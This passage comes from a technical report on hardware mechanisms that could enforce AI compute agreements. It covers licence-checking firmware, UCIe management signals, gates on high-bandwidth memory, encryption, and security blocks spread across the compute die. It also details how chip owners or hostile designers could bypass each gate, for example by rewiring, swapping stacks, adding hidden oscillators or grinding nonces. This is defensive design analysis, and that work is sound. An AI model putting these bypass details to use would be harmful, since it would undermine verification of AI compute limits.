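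Petrie estimated in 2024 that a willing chipmaker could produce a proof of concept for firmware licensing in three months, a more robust version in six, and a release for existing chips within a year. He thought it was probably simpler than Nvidia's 2021 limits on cryptocurrency mining, because the firmware would not have to distinguish between kinds of work. A hardware version would take two to four years. Both versions could use the same licence format, so a regulator could start with firmware and move to stronger gates as new chips arrived.

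The main risk is that the owner controls the server, which has many routes into the chip. Gu and colleagues read every address in the H100's 16-megabyte control region and found that about 333,000 of its 4.2 million entries returned usable values. When they turned on confidential computing, a mode that protects a customer's data from whoever runs the server, only 1,042 did. Nvidia has not published what those entries do. The mode would leave fewer ways to interfere with a licence check, but its designers did not intend it to withstand someone who opens the package.

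### Management signals in the UCIe standard

A security die that sends commands needs a connection that the compute die supports. UCIe, the open standard for links between chiplets, has defined one since version 2.0, released in August 2024. Negi and Dixit's *From Discovery To High-Speed Delivery* describes its management layer, which carries control messages separately from ordinary data. One component, the director, discovers the others, gives each chiplet an identity and configures it. Each participating chiplet contains management elements that receive the messages, and a bridge can connect the network to the server.

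UCIe 3.0, released in August 2025, added faster and more urgent signals. The table draws on *Introducing the UCIe 3.0 Specification* (Das Sharma, 2025) and includes inferences about how a gate could use these signals.

| Feature | What the receiving die must do | Possible use in a gate |
|---|---|---|
| Management messages (2.0) | Answer the director and accept its settings | Read the compute die's state or change its configuration |
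| Early firmware download (3.0) | Wait for the director to deliver its first changeable firmware, then boot from it | Withhold that firmware |
| Priority packets (3.0) | Recognise an interruption on the control wires and act on a short message | Send an urgent stop command |
| Fast throttle (3.0) | Slow down when a shared wire changes level | Limit an unlicensed die |
| Emergency shutdown (3.0) | Nothing, if the power source responds to the package's signal | Cut the supply |

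Early firmware download closely resembles the gate described at the start of this section. The chiplet companies wanted to avoid giving every chiplet its own flash memory, so the director fetches the firmware and delivers it through simple registers while the receiving chiplet waits. A security die acting as the director could withhold the firmware. The control wires run at 800 megabits per second, so a one-megabyte first stage would take about ten milliseconds to deliver. A compute die from a cooperative maker could boot this way with little new design work, but once booted it would keep running without the director.

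Priority packets can reach a running die. They interrupt other traffic on the control wires and take at most 60 nanoseconds each to transfer. Each carries only a 23-bit message, which is too short for a secure code because an attacker could try all 8.4 million possibilities in about half a second. If the makers of both dies agreed on the format, six packets in a row could carry a 128-bit code in about 260 nanoseconds.

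Messages from a security die should carry a sequence number as well as authentication, and the compute die should treat a missing message as an order to stop. Gu and colleagues found that the H100's driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the management processor but leaves some of the queue's bookkeeping data unprotected, which could let an attacker repeat, reorder or drop commands.

The throttle and shutdown signals use open-drain wires. Any chiplet can pull such a wire low, and a resistor pulls it back high when no chiplet is pulling it low. This lets several chiplets raise an alarm at the same time, but the design works poorly as a treaty gate. If low means "shut down", a cut wire looks like normal operation, so the gate fails open. A faulty or hostile chiplet could also shut down the whole package at any time.

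Emergency shutdown differs from the other signals because the package sends it to its power source to have the supplies cut. If a regulator cut them, the compute die could not prevent it. A gate could reuse this path, but it would then be a power gate that depends on a separate regulator, and an attacker could defeat it by cutting the signal wire.

These management features are optional. The UCIe Consortium, the industry group behind the standard, says version 3.0 lets companies implement only the ones they need. The consortium's *UCIe 2.0 Specification* (2024) defines only one security function, access control. The director can also reach test and debugging circuits, which a compute die's maker would hesitate to open to an outsider. Nvidia sits on the consortium's board, but Rubin's two compute dies communicate through Nvidia's own link, and no public description shows that they accept UCIe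 management commands. A security die could use those commands only if Nvidia built in support for them.

### Who holds the keys

In most of these designs, the authoriser's private key signs licences and the maker's private key signs the compute die's firmware. If the authoriser refuses a licence but the maker signs firmware that ignores the refusal, the chips will still run. To prevent this, the boot ROM could require every firmware release to carry signatures from both the maker and an outside body. Caliptra 2.1 already has a related feature that lets a device's owner endorse the code the device runs.

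The outside body would have to read the firmware before signing it, so the maker would have to disclose much or all of its source code. Urgent security fixes would wait for both signatures, and either side could block an update by withholding its signature. The maker would still write the boot ROM, and inspectors would have to trust that it required both signatures.

The authoriser's key needs protection against loss as well as theft. If someone destroyed every copy, no chip could obtain a new licence. Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several countries or regions, a quorum of parties for each signature, and separate keys for different batches of chips. With a million chips in 100 batches, one stolen key would unlock 10,000 chips, which is still the scale of misuse that his off-switch is meant to prevent. Smaller batches would reduce the damage from a stolen key, but the factory wires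 the public key into the circuit, so each additional key would require changing the manufacturing masks.

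## Gating access to high-bandwidth memory

An accelerator reads its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) billions of times a second, so a gate on that memory, unlike a gate on firmware, can stop a die that is already working. An owner would also struggle to bypass the gate, because the data cross the interposer on thousands of wires, whereas a reference clock needs only a pair. However, a security die that relayed all the traffic on those wires would need as much bandwidth as the memory itself, which would make it large and expensive.

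### How a compute die reaches its memory

Yogananda and Li (2026), in *Beyond Host-Side Control*, simulated different ways of dividing the work of reaching HBM4 between the compute die and the memory stack. In the usual arrangement the compute die does nearly all of it, and a read takes this route:

1. An arithmetic unit needs a number that is not in the cache, the small, fast memory on the compute die. The request goes to a memory controller at the die's edge.
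2. The controller works out which part of which stack holds the number, and waits until that part is free.
3. The controller issues a command that opens a row of memory cells, then a command to read from the row.
4. The physical interface, a block of circuits that drives the wires, sends the commands across the interposer to a matching interface on the base die.
5. The base die passes the commands up through vertical connections to one of the memory dies, and the data return the same way.

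Memory cells leak charge, so the controller also sends refresh commands that rewrite each row about every 32 milliseconds.

Each memory stack has 2,048 data wires, so Rubin's eight stacks need 16,384. ServeTheHome gives 24,576 for the 12 stacks of AMD's MI455X, with each wire running at about 7.6 gigabits per second. Yogananda and Li put the compute die's interface to one stack at about 8 by 2.5 millimetres. At that size, the interfaces to the four stacks beside each Rubin compute die would take up about 32 millimetres of edge, almost the whole of the die's longer side.

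Large models need this bandwidth to generate text quickly. Jon Peddie Research notes that producing each token draws both the model's weights and its record of the conversation through the memory system. If a model has 200 billion one-byte weights and uses all of them for every token, reading those 200 gigabytes at Rubin's 19.2 terabytes per second takes about 10 milliseconds. The GPU can therefore produce at most 96 tokens per second for each conversation, though it can serve many conversations with each pass through the weights.

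### What could still run without HBM

The MI455X has 192 megabytes of shared cache, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator*. Its HBM holds 2,250 times as much. At one byte per weight, the cache could hold a model of 192 million weights, about an eighth the size of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, with no room for working data. To run a model from the cache alone, the owner would also need firmware that treats the cache as ordinary storage, since a cache normally keeps copies of data stored elsewhere. Server processors already use their cache this way briefly at start-up, before their main memory works.

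An owner with many packages could split a larger model among them. A model with a trillion weights of half a byte each takes up 500 gigabytes and would fill the caches of about 2,600 MI455X packages. Some chips are designed to run models split this way. Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 specs breakdown* lists the Groq 3, a chip for running trained models, with about 500 megabytes of on-chip memory. The links between packages in accelerators built around HBM are slow for this job, and the owner would have to write the software, but a state with 10,000 diverted packages might think it worthwhile.

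The owner could also use the server's own memory. NVIDIA lists the link between a Vera CPU and its two Rubin GPUs at 1.8 terabytes per second. If that figure counts both directions, as NVIDIA's bandwidth figures usually do, each GPU can receive 0.45 terabytes per second, about 1/43 of its HBM bandwidth. The 200-billion-weight model would then produce about two tokens per second for each conversation.

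Training would suffer less, because multiplying two large blocks of numbers uses each number thousands of times. This estimate assumes Rubin has the same 192 megabytes of cache as the MI455X, though Nvidia's figure may differ. A block of 4,000 by 4,000 two-byte numbers takes 32 megabytes, so the cache can hold six blocks, with two inputs and a result in use and three more moving in or out. Each multiplication takes 128 billion operations and needs 64 megabytes of new input, which arrives in 142 microseconds. That allows about 0.9 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion operations per second). Nvidia's figures imply a peak of 4 petaflops per GPU at this precision, so the GPU could reach about a fifth of its peak without HBM.

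Real training would run slower, because it includes steps that use each number only once or twice. Even so, an HBM gate severely limits large workloads but does not stop all of them. To stop them all, the security die would also have to restrict the links to the server and to other GPUs, because the compute die could use their memory instead.

### Five places for a gate

The table compares five ways to withhold HBM. The power figures are estimates for Rubin at full memory speed, and the other entries are inferences from how memory systems work.

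| Gate | Why the compute die loses its memory | Extra power | What could defeat it | Cooperation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security die in the data path | Physical dependence | 58 to 184 W | Moving the dies to a new interposer | Interface help and a new package, plus the memory maker's timing documents |
| Monitors in an active interposer | Physical dependence | Perhaps 15 W, if they handle commands only | Rewiring the command lines | Interface help from the designers of the compute die and the memory, plus the interposer's maker |
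| Logic in the HBM base die | Physical dependence, if the compute die's maker does not control the base die | Under 1 W per stack | Ungated replacement stacks, or a hidden bypass in the base die | The memory maker must build it, along with whoever designs the base die |
| Encryption engines on the compute die, with keys in the security die | Logical obedience | About 150 W | An engine that accepts another key | Built-in support, but nothing from the memory maker |
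| Control of the memory's reset, start-up or supply | Physical dependence on working memory | Almost none | One thin wire per stack or supply | Package access or interface help, plus the memory maker's shutdown rules |

A gate has to cover every memory stack. If an owner unlocked one of Rubin's eight stacks, the GPU would have 36 gigabytes at 2.4 terabytes per second, which is enough to run many useful models quickly.

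### A security die in the data path

In the flexHEG design, Petrie and Aarne call a component on the main data path an interlock. If all data and instructions must pass through it, the parties can treat the accelerator as a black box and don't need to trust what happens inside. Petrie and Aarne consider four positions for the interlock: a block on the accelerator die, a chiplet beside it, part of the HBM, and a separate relay or switch on the network. The closer the interlock is to the arithmetic units, the more traffic it has to handle. An H100 moves about 3 terabytes per second to and from HBM, 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink and 128 gigabytes per second over PCIe.

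A security die between the compute die and HBM adds a second crossing, because each bit goes from the memory stack to the security die and then to the compute die. The H100's memory bandwidth is 3 terabytes (24 terabits) per second, so each picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) that the extra crossing uses per bit adds 24 watts. The same picojoule adds 154 watts at Rubin's 19.2 terabytes per second and 186 watts at the MI455X's 23.3.

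Yogananda and Li collect published figures for the energy used to send data between dies. The wide HBM interface uses 0.9 picojoules per bit. Narrower links use 0.6 in a measured circuit, 0.3 in the UCIe target, and 0.19 in the most efficient research circuit. But a narrow link sends data in packets, and Yogananda and Li find that the packets' addresses and headers double the number of bits on the wires. The table includes that doubling.

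| Type of extra crossing | Picojoules per useful bit | H100 | Rubin | MI455X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide HBM interface | 0.9 | 22 W | 138 W | 168 W |
| Narrow link, measured | 1.2 | 29 W | 184 W | 224 W |
| Narrow link, UCIe target | 0.6 | 14 W | 92 W | 112 W |
| Narrow link, best research circuit | 0.38 | 9 W | 58 W | 71 W |

The crossing would add 3% to 9% to the power draw of a package that uses about 2 kilowatts, not counting the power the security die would need to buffer or check the data.

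The die would also be large. With the wide interface on both sides, it would need to be 5 millimetres deep and 8 millimetres long for each memory stack. Rubin would need a strip of 160 square millimetres between each compute die and its memory, or 320 square millimetres in all. Inspectors could still audit the part that checks licences, but most of the silicon would be high-speed circuitry unrelated to security.

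Delay matters less than power. In Yogananda and Li's simulations, a link with a one-way delay of 10 nanoseconds added 20 to 23 nanoseconds to each read and hardly changed the bandwidth. At 40 nanoseconds, streaming fell to 84–93% of its original speed because the limit on requests in progress left the memory idle some of the time. On Rubin, an extra 20 nanoseconds would mean another 384 kilobytes in transit at any moment, or 12,000 more 32-byte requests.

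A standard HBM controller expects data at an exact time after each read command, so a security die in the path would break the timing. To avoid this, either the compute die's maker adjusts the controller, or the security die contains its own controller and imitates a memory stack to the compute die. In both cases, the security die's builder needs help with the interface.

A lower-power version would relay only the commands and their clock, not the data. The stack returns no data without a command to open a row. If commands amount to a tenth of the traffic, relaying them through the wide interface would use about 14 watts on Rubin. The compute die would depend on the gate just as much, although an attacker would have fewer wires to replace. No published design appears to do this.

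### Monitors in an active interposer

An active interposer can inspect traffic without a second crossing, because the wires already run through it. In an earlier paper also called *2.5D Root of Trust*, Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues (2020) simulated 64 Arm Cortex-M0 cores, which are very small processors, in four chiplets surrounded by four one-megabyte memory chiplets. They assumed that the core chiplets contained malicious circuits or ran malicious code. They put the bus that connects the chiplets inside the interposer, with a monitor in front of each memory.

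Each monitor checks both addresses and data. The address check compares a request with up to 16 rules, each giving a core, a range of addresses and permission to read, write or both. If no rule allows the request, it never reaches the memory, and the core receives an error message. The data check looks at the values in write requests, so it can stop a core from copying a particular secret key into shared memory. The interposer's own circuits label each request with its sender, which prevents one core from posing as another.

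Adding the monitors raised power by 12.95%, from 266 to 301 milliwatts. It also increased the area of the logic cells by 9.18% and the delay of the slowest path by 1.13%. Each doubling of the number of rules roughly doubled most of these overheads, though the delay grew more slowly. A treaty gate could use this design by deleting every rule when a licence expires, since the monitors block anything that no rule permits.

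In *Coherence Attacks and Countermeasures in Interposer-Based Systems* (2021), Chacon, Mandal and colleagues object that the 2020 system is too simple. In modern multi-chiplet processors, caches exchange messages to keep their copies of shared data consistent. A malicious chiplet can read those messages to learn which addresses its neighbours are writing, without breaking any rule about memory access. Chacon and colleagues used this to build a hidden channel that leaked data at up to 4.22 megabits per second.

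Williams and colleagues propose a checker at each point where a chiplet's messages enter the interposer. It compares the address in each message with the chiplet's permissions. These checks reduced performance by an average of 4% on a simulated 64-core RISC-V processor. The loss depended on how often a program had to go beyond its own caches, and was very small for programs that rarely did.

Neither result applies directly to HBM traffic. The slowest path in the 2020 system takes 9.83 nanoseconds, which limits it to about 100 million clock cycles per second. A 32-bit connection at that speed carries 0.4 gigabytes per second, while one of Rubin's HBM stacks carries 2,400. The 4% figure comes from ordinary processor benchmarks, but an accelerator generating text accesses memory almost constantly, which is when the checkers add the most overhead.

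Both designs inspect requests labelled with a sender and an address. In a standard HBM package, however, the controller on the compute die turns each request into row and column commands before it reaches the interposer, and all the commands come from one sender. A monitor on the interposer could count or block commands, but it could not identify which program or processor had caused them.

Nabeel and colleagues exclude physical attacks by the end user and assume that the system runs in a trusted setting. They had in mind a government agency protecting its own computer from untrusted parts. Under a treaty, the computer's owner is the main opponent, so their results do not show how well an interposer would resist an owner with a probe station and spare packages.

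#### Objections to a separate security chiplet

Nabeel and colleagues rejected putting the security features in a separate chiplet on a passive interposer for two reasons. All communication between chiplets would have to pass through the security chiplet, which would become a bottleneck. Both the interposer and the chiplet would also need trustworthy manufacturing, which might cancel the savings from using off-the-shelf parts. Williams and colleagues add that a malicious chiplet can misbehave outside the limited traffic that a security chiplet monitors, and that an untrusted factory might compromise the security chiplet itself.

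*Security Helper Chiplets*, which argues for a central security die, partly answers the bottleneck objection. Aghanoury and colleagues sort security features by whether they mainly need silicon area or connections. For a given area, a unit that watches a data bus needs roughly a hundred times as many connections as an encryption engine. Their cost comparison, in which a 65-nanometre security chiplet serves three 7-nanometre ones, covers features between these extremes. An HBM relay would be near the end that needs the most connections, and the bottleneck objection applies to it in full.

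A gate that opens or closes once a day doesn't have this problem, because it can send its decision to a small circuit near the memory and stay out of the data path. The objection about limited visibility is also much weaker, because a gate can block traffic without observing it. The objection still applies to metering, since a security die that counted memory traffic would miss any work the compute die did entirely from its cache.

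If the security features moved into an interposer beneath Rubin, inspectors would have to examine a part several times larger than a security die. However, logic fills only 2.68% of the interposer's area in the design that Williams and colleagues describe, and the rest is mostly wiring.

### Encrypting the memory traffic

An encryption engine between the controller and the physical interface would encrypt everything the compute die writes to HBM and decrypt everything it reads. Petrie and Aarne suggest AES-GCM, a common encryption method, for the flexHEG design. The engine uses a secret key and a counter to generate a stream of random-looking bits, which it combines with the data. The reader generates the same stream to recover the data. The engine can generate the stream before the data arrive, so encryption adds almost no delay. AES-GCM also computes a short code that reveals any tampering.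 The counter must never repeat under the same key, because one repetition can let an attacker work out the key.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's HBM traffic would take about 11% of its computing power. They assume 75 operations per byte, about 50 for encryption and 25 for the tamper check. At 3 terabytes per second, that is 225 trillion operations per second, compared with the H100's capacity of 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second. They note that dedicated hardware might do better.

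The 11% estimate equals 80 watts on a chip limited to 700 watts, or 3.3 picojoules per bit. An AES circuit that Intel engineers described in 2011, built in a 45-nanometre process, used roughly 3 picojoules per bit with keys of the same length. If the energy per logic operation has since fallen about fivefold, a modern engine would need about 0.7 picojoules per bit, or 1 with the tamper check. That would be 24 watts on the H100, or 3.4% of its power, so the 11% estimate is probably about three times too high for dedicated hardware.

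Newer accelerators lose much of that advantage, because memory bandwidth has grown faster than power. At 1 picojoule per bit, encryption would take 154 watts on Rubin, about 8% of its power. AMD's MI455X has about 2.9 times the memory bandwidth of its predecessor, so encrypting its traffic would take about 2.9 times as much power.

Encrypting high-bandwidth memory adds a lot of overhead and doesn't gate access by itself. Suppose the security die holds the key and releases it only when a licence is valid. The compute die both encrypts and decrypts the data, so any key works, including one it generates itself. Withholding the original key makes the memory's current contents unreadable, but the owner can reload the model from disk under a new key. To prevent this, the encryption engine has to reject every key that doesn't come from the security die. The compute die's maker designs that engine,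 so the gate relies entirely on the compute die's logic obeying the security die.

Keys are more useful between packages, because another device holds the matching key. In the flexHEG design, each guarantee processor generates a key for the data its accelerator sends and shares it only with approved recipients. An unapproved accelerator cannot read this data, so it cannot join a training run that spans many packages. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting NVLink traffic on an H100 takes about 3% of its computing power. At 1 picojoule per bit, encryption would use 7 watts, or roughly 1%. This restriction works only while each package's encryption hardware is intact. Stealing one accelerator's keys would let an attacker read or forge messages from every device that had shared a key with it.

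### Controlling the memory's reset, start-up or supply

HBM stacks need their own power, a reset signal and a start-up routine before they can store anything. A security die could control any of these using only a few wires and producing almost no heat.

The start-up routine is the weakest of the three because, as with firmware, the compute die no longer needs it once the stacks are running. Holding the reset line works at any time, but the compute die presumably drives that line in existing packages, so the builder would have to route it through the security die. To bypass this control, an attacker would need to hold one wire per stack at its "run" level.

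Of the memory's power supplies, the best one for the security die to control is the higher-voltage rail that opens rows of memory cells. It carries little current, so a small security die could deliver it. A hidden backup would also be harder to build than for a small rail on the compute die, because another company makes the circuits that need the voltage. The compute die's maker would have to secretly route current to them through the package, where inspectors could look for the extra wiring. An owner could still supply the rail from outside.

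All of these methods destroy the contents of the memory, so the security die would have to warn the server first, as it would before resetting the compute die. Restarting the stacks also requires recalibrating the interface. Blocking only the read and write commands lets refresh continue, so the memory keeps its contents and the job can resume when a new licence arrives.

### Logic in the HBM base die

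The base die is the only place where a small circuit can block a whole stack without a relay, because every command and byte already passes through it. Until recently, it was poorly suited to logic. *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (2026) explains that earlier generations made the base die in the same process as the memory cells, while HBM4 uses a logic process that leaves room for extra circuits. Yogananda and Li cite a recent 12-layer stack whose base die is made in a 4-nanometre process.

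A gate in each memory stack's base die could use a secret key shared with the security die at the factory. The security die would send the base die the same kind of regular authenticated messages that it could send to firmware. If the messages stopped, the base die would ignore commands to open rows but keep refreshing the memory, so the gate would fail closed without losing the owner's data. The security die would need only a slow connection to each stack.

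The base die lies beneath a stack of memory dies, so an attacker can't reach its circuits from above without destroying the memory. The remaining physical option is to remove each of the package's eight stacks from the interposer and attach an ungated one in its place. This would be hard for smugglers, but a state with its own HBM production and packaging plants might manage it.

Yogananda and Li's results suggest that heat would not be an obstacle to putting a licence check in the base die. Moving the complete memory controller there adds 0.49 watts of controller power per stack, and a licence check would need far less. In their model, each extra watt in the base die warms the hottest memory die by 2.33 degrees.

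The gate has to block memory commands, because a busy accelerator could keep using its memory if the gate only withheld refresh. Yogananda and Li find refresh the easiest function to move into the base die, requiring 0.24 square millimetres and 0.12 watts, but reading a row also restores its charge. At full speed, Rubin's compute dies can read all of their HBM in about 15 milliseconds, less than half the usual 32-millisecond refresh period, so they could keep the memory intact by reading it.

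#### The move to custom base dies

Accelerator designers have their own reasons to put more logic in the base die. Yogananda and Li compare a standard HBM4 connection with a design that moves the controller into the stack and replaces the wide interface with a narrow link. For each stack, the compute die recovers 16.85 square millimetres and 61% of the edge that the interface used, while the base die gains 7.06 square millimetres of circuits. Eight stacks would free about 135 square millimetres across two compute dies. The hottest memory die warms from 85 to 89.5 degrees with the measured link, but cools to 82.8 degrees at the UCIe target.

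Nvidia announced a product of this kind, NVHBM, in August 2026. It moves Nvidia's memory controller into the stack and uses a narrower interface. The company claims up to 30% more bandwidth, 15% less memory power and up to 67% less interface area than HBM4E, the unreleased next version of the standard. TechRadar's *Nvidia unveils custom high-bandwidth memory promising higher bandwidth and lower power use* reports that HBM4E is still at the sampling stage, with a launch expected in 2027, and that Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna Labs, is the only named partner for NVHBM.

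NVHBM is for other companies' accelerators, but NVIDIA says it uses the same technology as NVIDIA's own future GPUs. Mujtaba reports in *NVIDIA Feynman GPU Gets 3D Die-Stacking, Custom HBM, & Next-Gen Rosa CPU* that the planned Feynman generation will have custom HBM. A gate in the base die would therefore fit the industry's direction, and designers could add it while they were already redesigning that die.

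The narrow link would make it harder for an attacker to bypass the gate by swapping the memory stack. Any HBM4 stack can replace a gated one that uses a standard interface, but a private interface requires stacks made for that accelerator, and every such stack could contain the gate. The controller in the stack can also serve several compute dies at once, so one gate could cover them all.

In a standard base die, the memory maker designs the circuit that blocks the commands, with no involvement from the compute die's maker. NVHBM puts Nvidia's own controller in the base die, so a rival state that feared a hidden bypass in Nvidia's compute die would have the same fear about the base die. The parties could require the memory maker to build a separate block between Nvidia's controller and the vertical connections to the memory, publish its design, and open it to inspection. Nvidia and the memory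 maker would both have to agree, and inspectors would have to confirm that no connection went around the block.

Petrie and Aarne note that major memory makers are trying to add computing circuits to HBM, and regard those circuits as a promising place for guarantee logic. The circuits could take snapshots of the memory or recheck a random sample of the accelerator's calculations. But they could also do AI arithmetic inside the stack, which a gate that blocks only the compute die's commands would not stop, so a base die containing them would need its own permission to run.

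## What the compute die's designer must build in, and which gates to combine

Every gate described so far has a weakness, and a second gate can often cover it. The best pair depends on how much the compute die's designer will help and whether that designer might cheat. The table compares the gates. Its times and watts are estimates for a 1,250-ampere compute die or a Rubin package, and its other entries are inferences from how chips work. The times for the memory gates assume that the package has 192 megabytes of cache, an amount Rubin would read in about 10 microseconds at its full memory speed.

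| Gate | Basis | Cooperation needed | Time to stop | Main cost | What the die or its owner could use instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main regulator inside the security die | Physical dependence | Interface help and a new package | Under 1 µs | About 100 W and at least 220 mm² | Current through exposed contacts |
| Commands to a separate regulator | Physical dependence, if the regulator obeys | Package access and the regulator maker's help, usually interface help | Under 1 µs in the package, about 10 µs on the board | A second chip to audit | A substitute regulator |
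| One small rail | Physical dependence, if there is no backup | Interface help, or built-in support to exclude backups | Up to tens of µs | About 1 W | A regulator on the die, or a thin wire |
| Power switches on the compute die | Logical obedience | Built-in support | About 0.1 µs | About 10 W | Circuits that bypass the switches |
| Reference clock | Physical dependence, if there is no other source of ticks | Interface help, or built-in support to exclude backups | Microseconds, if it stops | Almost none | An oscillator on the die or the board |
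| Fast clock | Physical dependence, on the same condition | Built-in support | Nanoseconds | Timing errors and slower reaction to voltage dips | An oscillator on the die |
| Clock-gating or frequency commands | Logical obedience | Interface help or built-in support | Nanoseconds to milliseconds | Almost none | Circuits that ignore the command |
| Reset line | Logical obedience | Package access and help with timing | Microseconds | Loss of the memory's contents | A wire held at "run" |
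| Firmware image or key | Logical obedience | Interface help or built-in support | At the next boot | Forced restarts | A leaked copy |
| Firmware that checks licences | Logical obedience | Interface help | About 1 second, with regular messages | The maker's engineering time | Flawed or replaced firmware |
| Security die in the HBM path | Physical dependence | Interface help and a new package | About 10 µs | 58 to 184 W and 320 mm² | Cache and server memory |
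| Command monitors in an active interposer | Physical dependence | Interface help and the interposer's maker | About 10 µs | Perhaps 15 W | Cache, server memory or rewired command lines |
| Gate in the HBM base die | Physical dependence, if another company designs the base die | The memory maker's help | About 10 µs | Under 1 W per stack | Cache, server memory or replacement stacks |
| HBM reset or supply | Physical dependence on working memory | Package access or interface help | About 10 µs | Loss of the memory's contents | Cache, server memory or a thin wire |
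| HBM encryption with outside keys | Logical obedience | Built-in support | About 10 µs | About 150 W | An engine that accepts another key |

The cheapest gates tend to be the easiest to replace. The main exception is the gate in the HBM base die, but the memory maker would have to build it.

### Three kinds of designer

A cooperative designer changes the compute die to suit the gate, for example by leaving out spare oscillators and backup supplies, adding isolation cells around the core, and requiring an outside body's signature on the firmware.

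The die could also help destroy itself if someone broke into the package. Petrie and Aarne describe spreading thousands or millions of antifuses across it. An antifuse is a tiny connection that starts open and closes permanently under high voltage. If the die worked only with a particular pattern of open and closed antifuses, a tamper sensor could ruin it by closing the rest. For an unmodified die, they suggest capacitors that would discharge a damaging voltage into it.

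If the compute die's designer cooperates, every gate in the table becomes usable against the owner, though the firmware gates still need a way to force a restart.

If the compute die's designer is indifferent, it supplies contact maps, voltage limits and timing, and lets the packager route wires through a security die, but doesn't change the compute die. The security die then can't use on-die power switches, an outside fast clock or enforced encryption keys. It can still use commands to an in-package regulator, the reset line and the HBM gates, though the gate in the base die needs the memory maker's help. Firmware that checks licences is possible only if the designer is willing to write and sign it.

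The reference clock and the small rail might also still work as control points if the designer is indifferent, and a laboratory could test this. An indifferent designer has hidden nothing, so if a few sample dies stop when they lose the reference clock, other dies of the same model should also stop. The laboratory would have to repeat the test for each firmware release and each clock setting that the owner can change, because a register may control whether a clock loop keeps running.

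A hostile designer could defeat far more gates by adding a spare oscillator, a hidden regulator and logic that ignores commands. The die would then escape both clock gates, the gate on the small rail and every gate that depends on the die's logic obeying commands. Tests on samples could not rule this out.

Controlling the main supply is much harder to defeat, since a die cannot generate its own power, but the die can draw power from its other rails. Suppose the designer had concealed switches that could deliver 150 watts from those rails to a core that normally uses 1,000. Running the core at 0.6 volts instead of 0.8 would cut the energy per operation to about 56%, so it could still do roughly a quarter of its normal work. Against a hostile designer, the gate therefore has to cover every rail that carries more than a few watts.

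A gate in an HBM base die also works against a hostile designer, if a company outside the designer's control builds it and inspectors can check the package for extra wiring. The parties would also have to gate the links to the server and to other GPUs, since the compute die could otherwise use memory outside the package.

In an agreement between the United States and China, each side would have to treat the other's chip designers as hostile, because a government could press its own companies to cheat. The assumption of an indifferent designer fits export licensing better, where the government that issues the licences trusts the designer and the opponent is a foreign owner or a smuggler.

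### Security blocks spread through the compute die

Petrie's 2025 proposal is the most demanding for the designer, and it needs no security die. Petrie would put thousands of small security blocks across the compute die, each running its own copy of the authorisation loop and doing one small, essential job. The simplest example is a switch that reads the first bit of a data packet's address and sends the packet left or right. When that block's allowance runs out, the packets stop moving and the calculation fails. Other blocks could perform additions.

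The licence checker needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and the random number generator needs about 70 transistors. Petrie rounds the total up to 40,000 transistors per block. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. The designer could put the blocks on signal paths with timing slack, so they would not slow the clock. Petrie would also place the transistors that do the essential job right beside those that check the licence, so that trying to cut out one would probably damage the other.

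This makes the physical attack much harder than an attack on a single security die, where the attacker might need to replace only one connection. Suppose an engineer with an ion-beam tool can bypass a block without harming the die 99.9% of the time. The chance of bypassing all 10,000 blocks is about 0.005%. Petrie expects an attacker would need to disable only a majority, but the chance of bypassing 5,001 is still less than 1%. At one minute per edit, 10,000 edits would also occupy the tool for about a week per die.

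But copies of the same circuit share its mistakes, so an error in the licence checker could open all 10,000 blocks, as could theft of the authoriser's private key. Petrie proposes mixing several designs on each die, including one that uses no cryptography. That design stores 10,000 secret bits that the authoriser also knows. Each nonce selects 50 of them, and a valid licence must contain those bits. With monthly licences, five years of use and a few restarts would take about 100 licences and reveal at most half the secret. An owner would then have to guess about 25 unknown bits to forge a licence, which would take up to a year at one guess per second.

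That estimate holds only if the owner cannot choose among nonces. With half the secret known, roughly one nonce in 2,100 involves 13 unknown bits or fewer. An owner who could request a new nonce every second would find one in about 36 minutes on average, and then need at most 8,192 guesses, which would take up to another two and a quarter hours. The block would have to limit how often it issues nonces, or retire the secret much sooner.

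Security blocks are also harder to audit than a security die. Petrie notes that an owner could write programs that use only the parts of the die without blocks, so someone has to check the layout to confirm that several blocks guard every path. A rival state would have to examine the whole compute die. Imaging a sample of finished chips might not be enough, because checking a scanned layout against its design code is an unsolved research problem, according to the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). Petrie and Aarne add that deep integration makes a mechanism harder to move to another accelerator.

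Petrie estimates that the blocks would send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces per request, and concedes that this may worry operators of data centres with no outside connection. Random numbers look the same as encrypted data, so a dishonest maker could leak secrets by disguising them as nonces. A single security die would send only 16 bytes.

The security blocks have no single physical point of failure, whereas one compromised security die can release the whole package. Ansari objects that the blocks lie exposed across the chip with no tamper-proof boundary around them, and prefers an enclosed processor for international verification. His objection matters less if an attacker needs thousands of edits. The maker is a harder problem because it could leave a path with no blocks on it. Security blocks therefore suit parties who trust the maker but not the owner, while a security die that controls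 the main supply can also restrain an untrusted maker.

### Moving an essential function off the compute die

As a middle course, a designer could move an essential function from the compute die to the security die. The compute die would stop without that function, and inspectors would have to study only the small security die.

The distance between the dies limits which functions can move to the security die. A request to the security die and its reply take about 20 nanoseconds, or 40 clock cycles at 2 gigahertz, so the compute die cannot wait for a function it needs on every cycle. If it needs a function only once every 10,000 cycles and pauses each time, it loses 0.4% of its speed.

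One candidate is address translation, which converts a program's addresses into real locations in memory. Accelerators can translate memory in pages of, say, 2 megabytes. Reading HBM at 19.2 terabytes per second, Rubin would go through about 9.6 million such pages every second. At 8 bytes per translation, the security die would have to send 77 megabytes per second, about 1/250,000 of the HBM traffic. When a licence lapsed, the security die would stop sending translations, and the compute die would soon run out of stored ones. The designer would have to remove any mode in which the compute die reaches memory without translation.

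An owner who worked out the function once could build a substitute security die for every package. To prevent this, the security die could encrypt its outputs with a key unique to each package. A hostile maker could still hide a second translation circuit among the roughly 168 billion transistors of a Rubin compute die, because any function simple enough to move to the security die is also small enough to duplicate.

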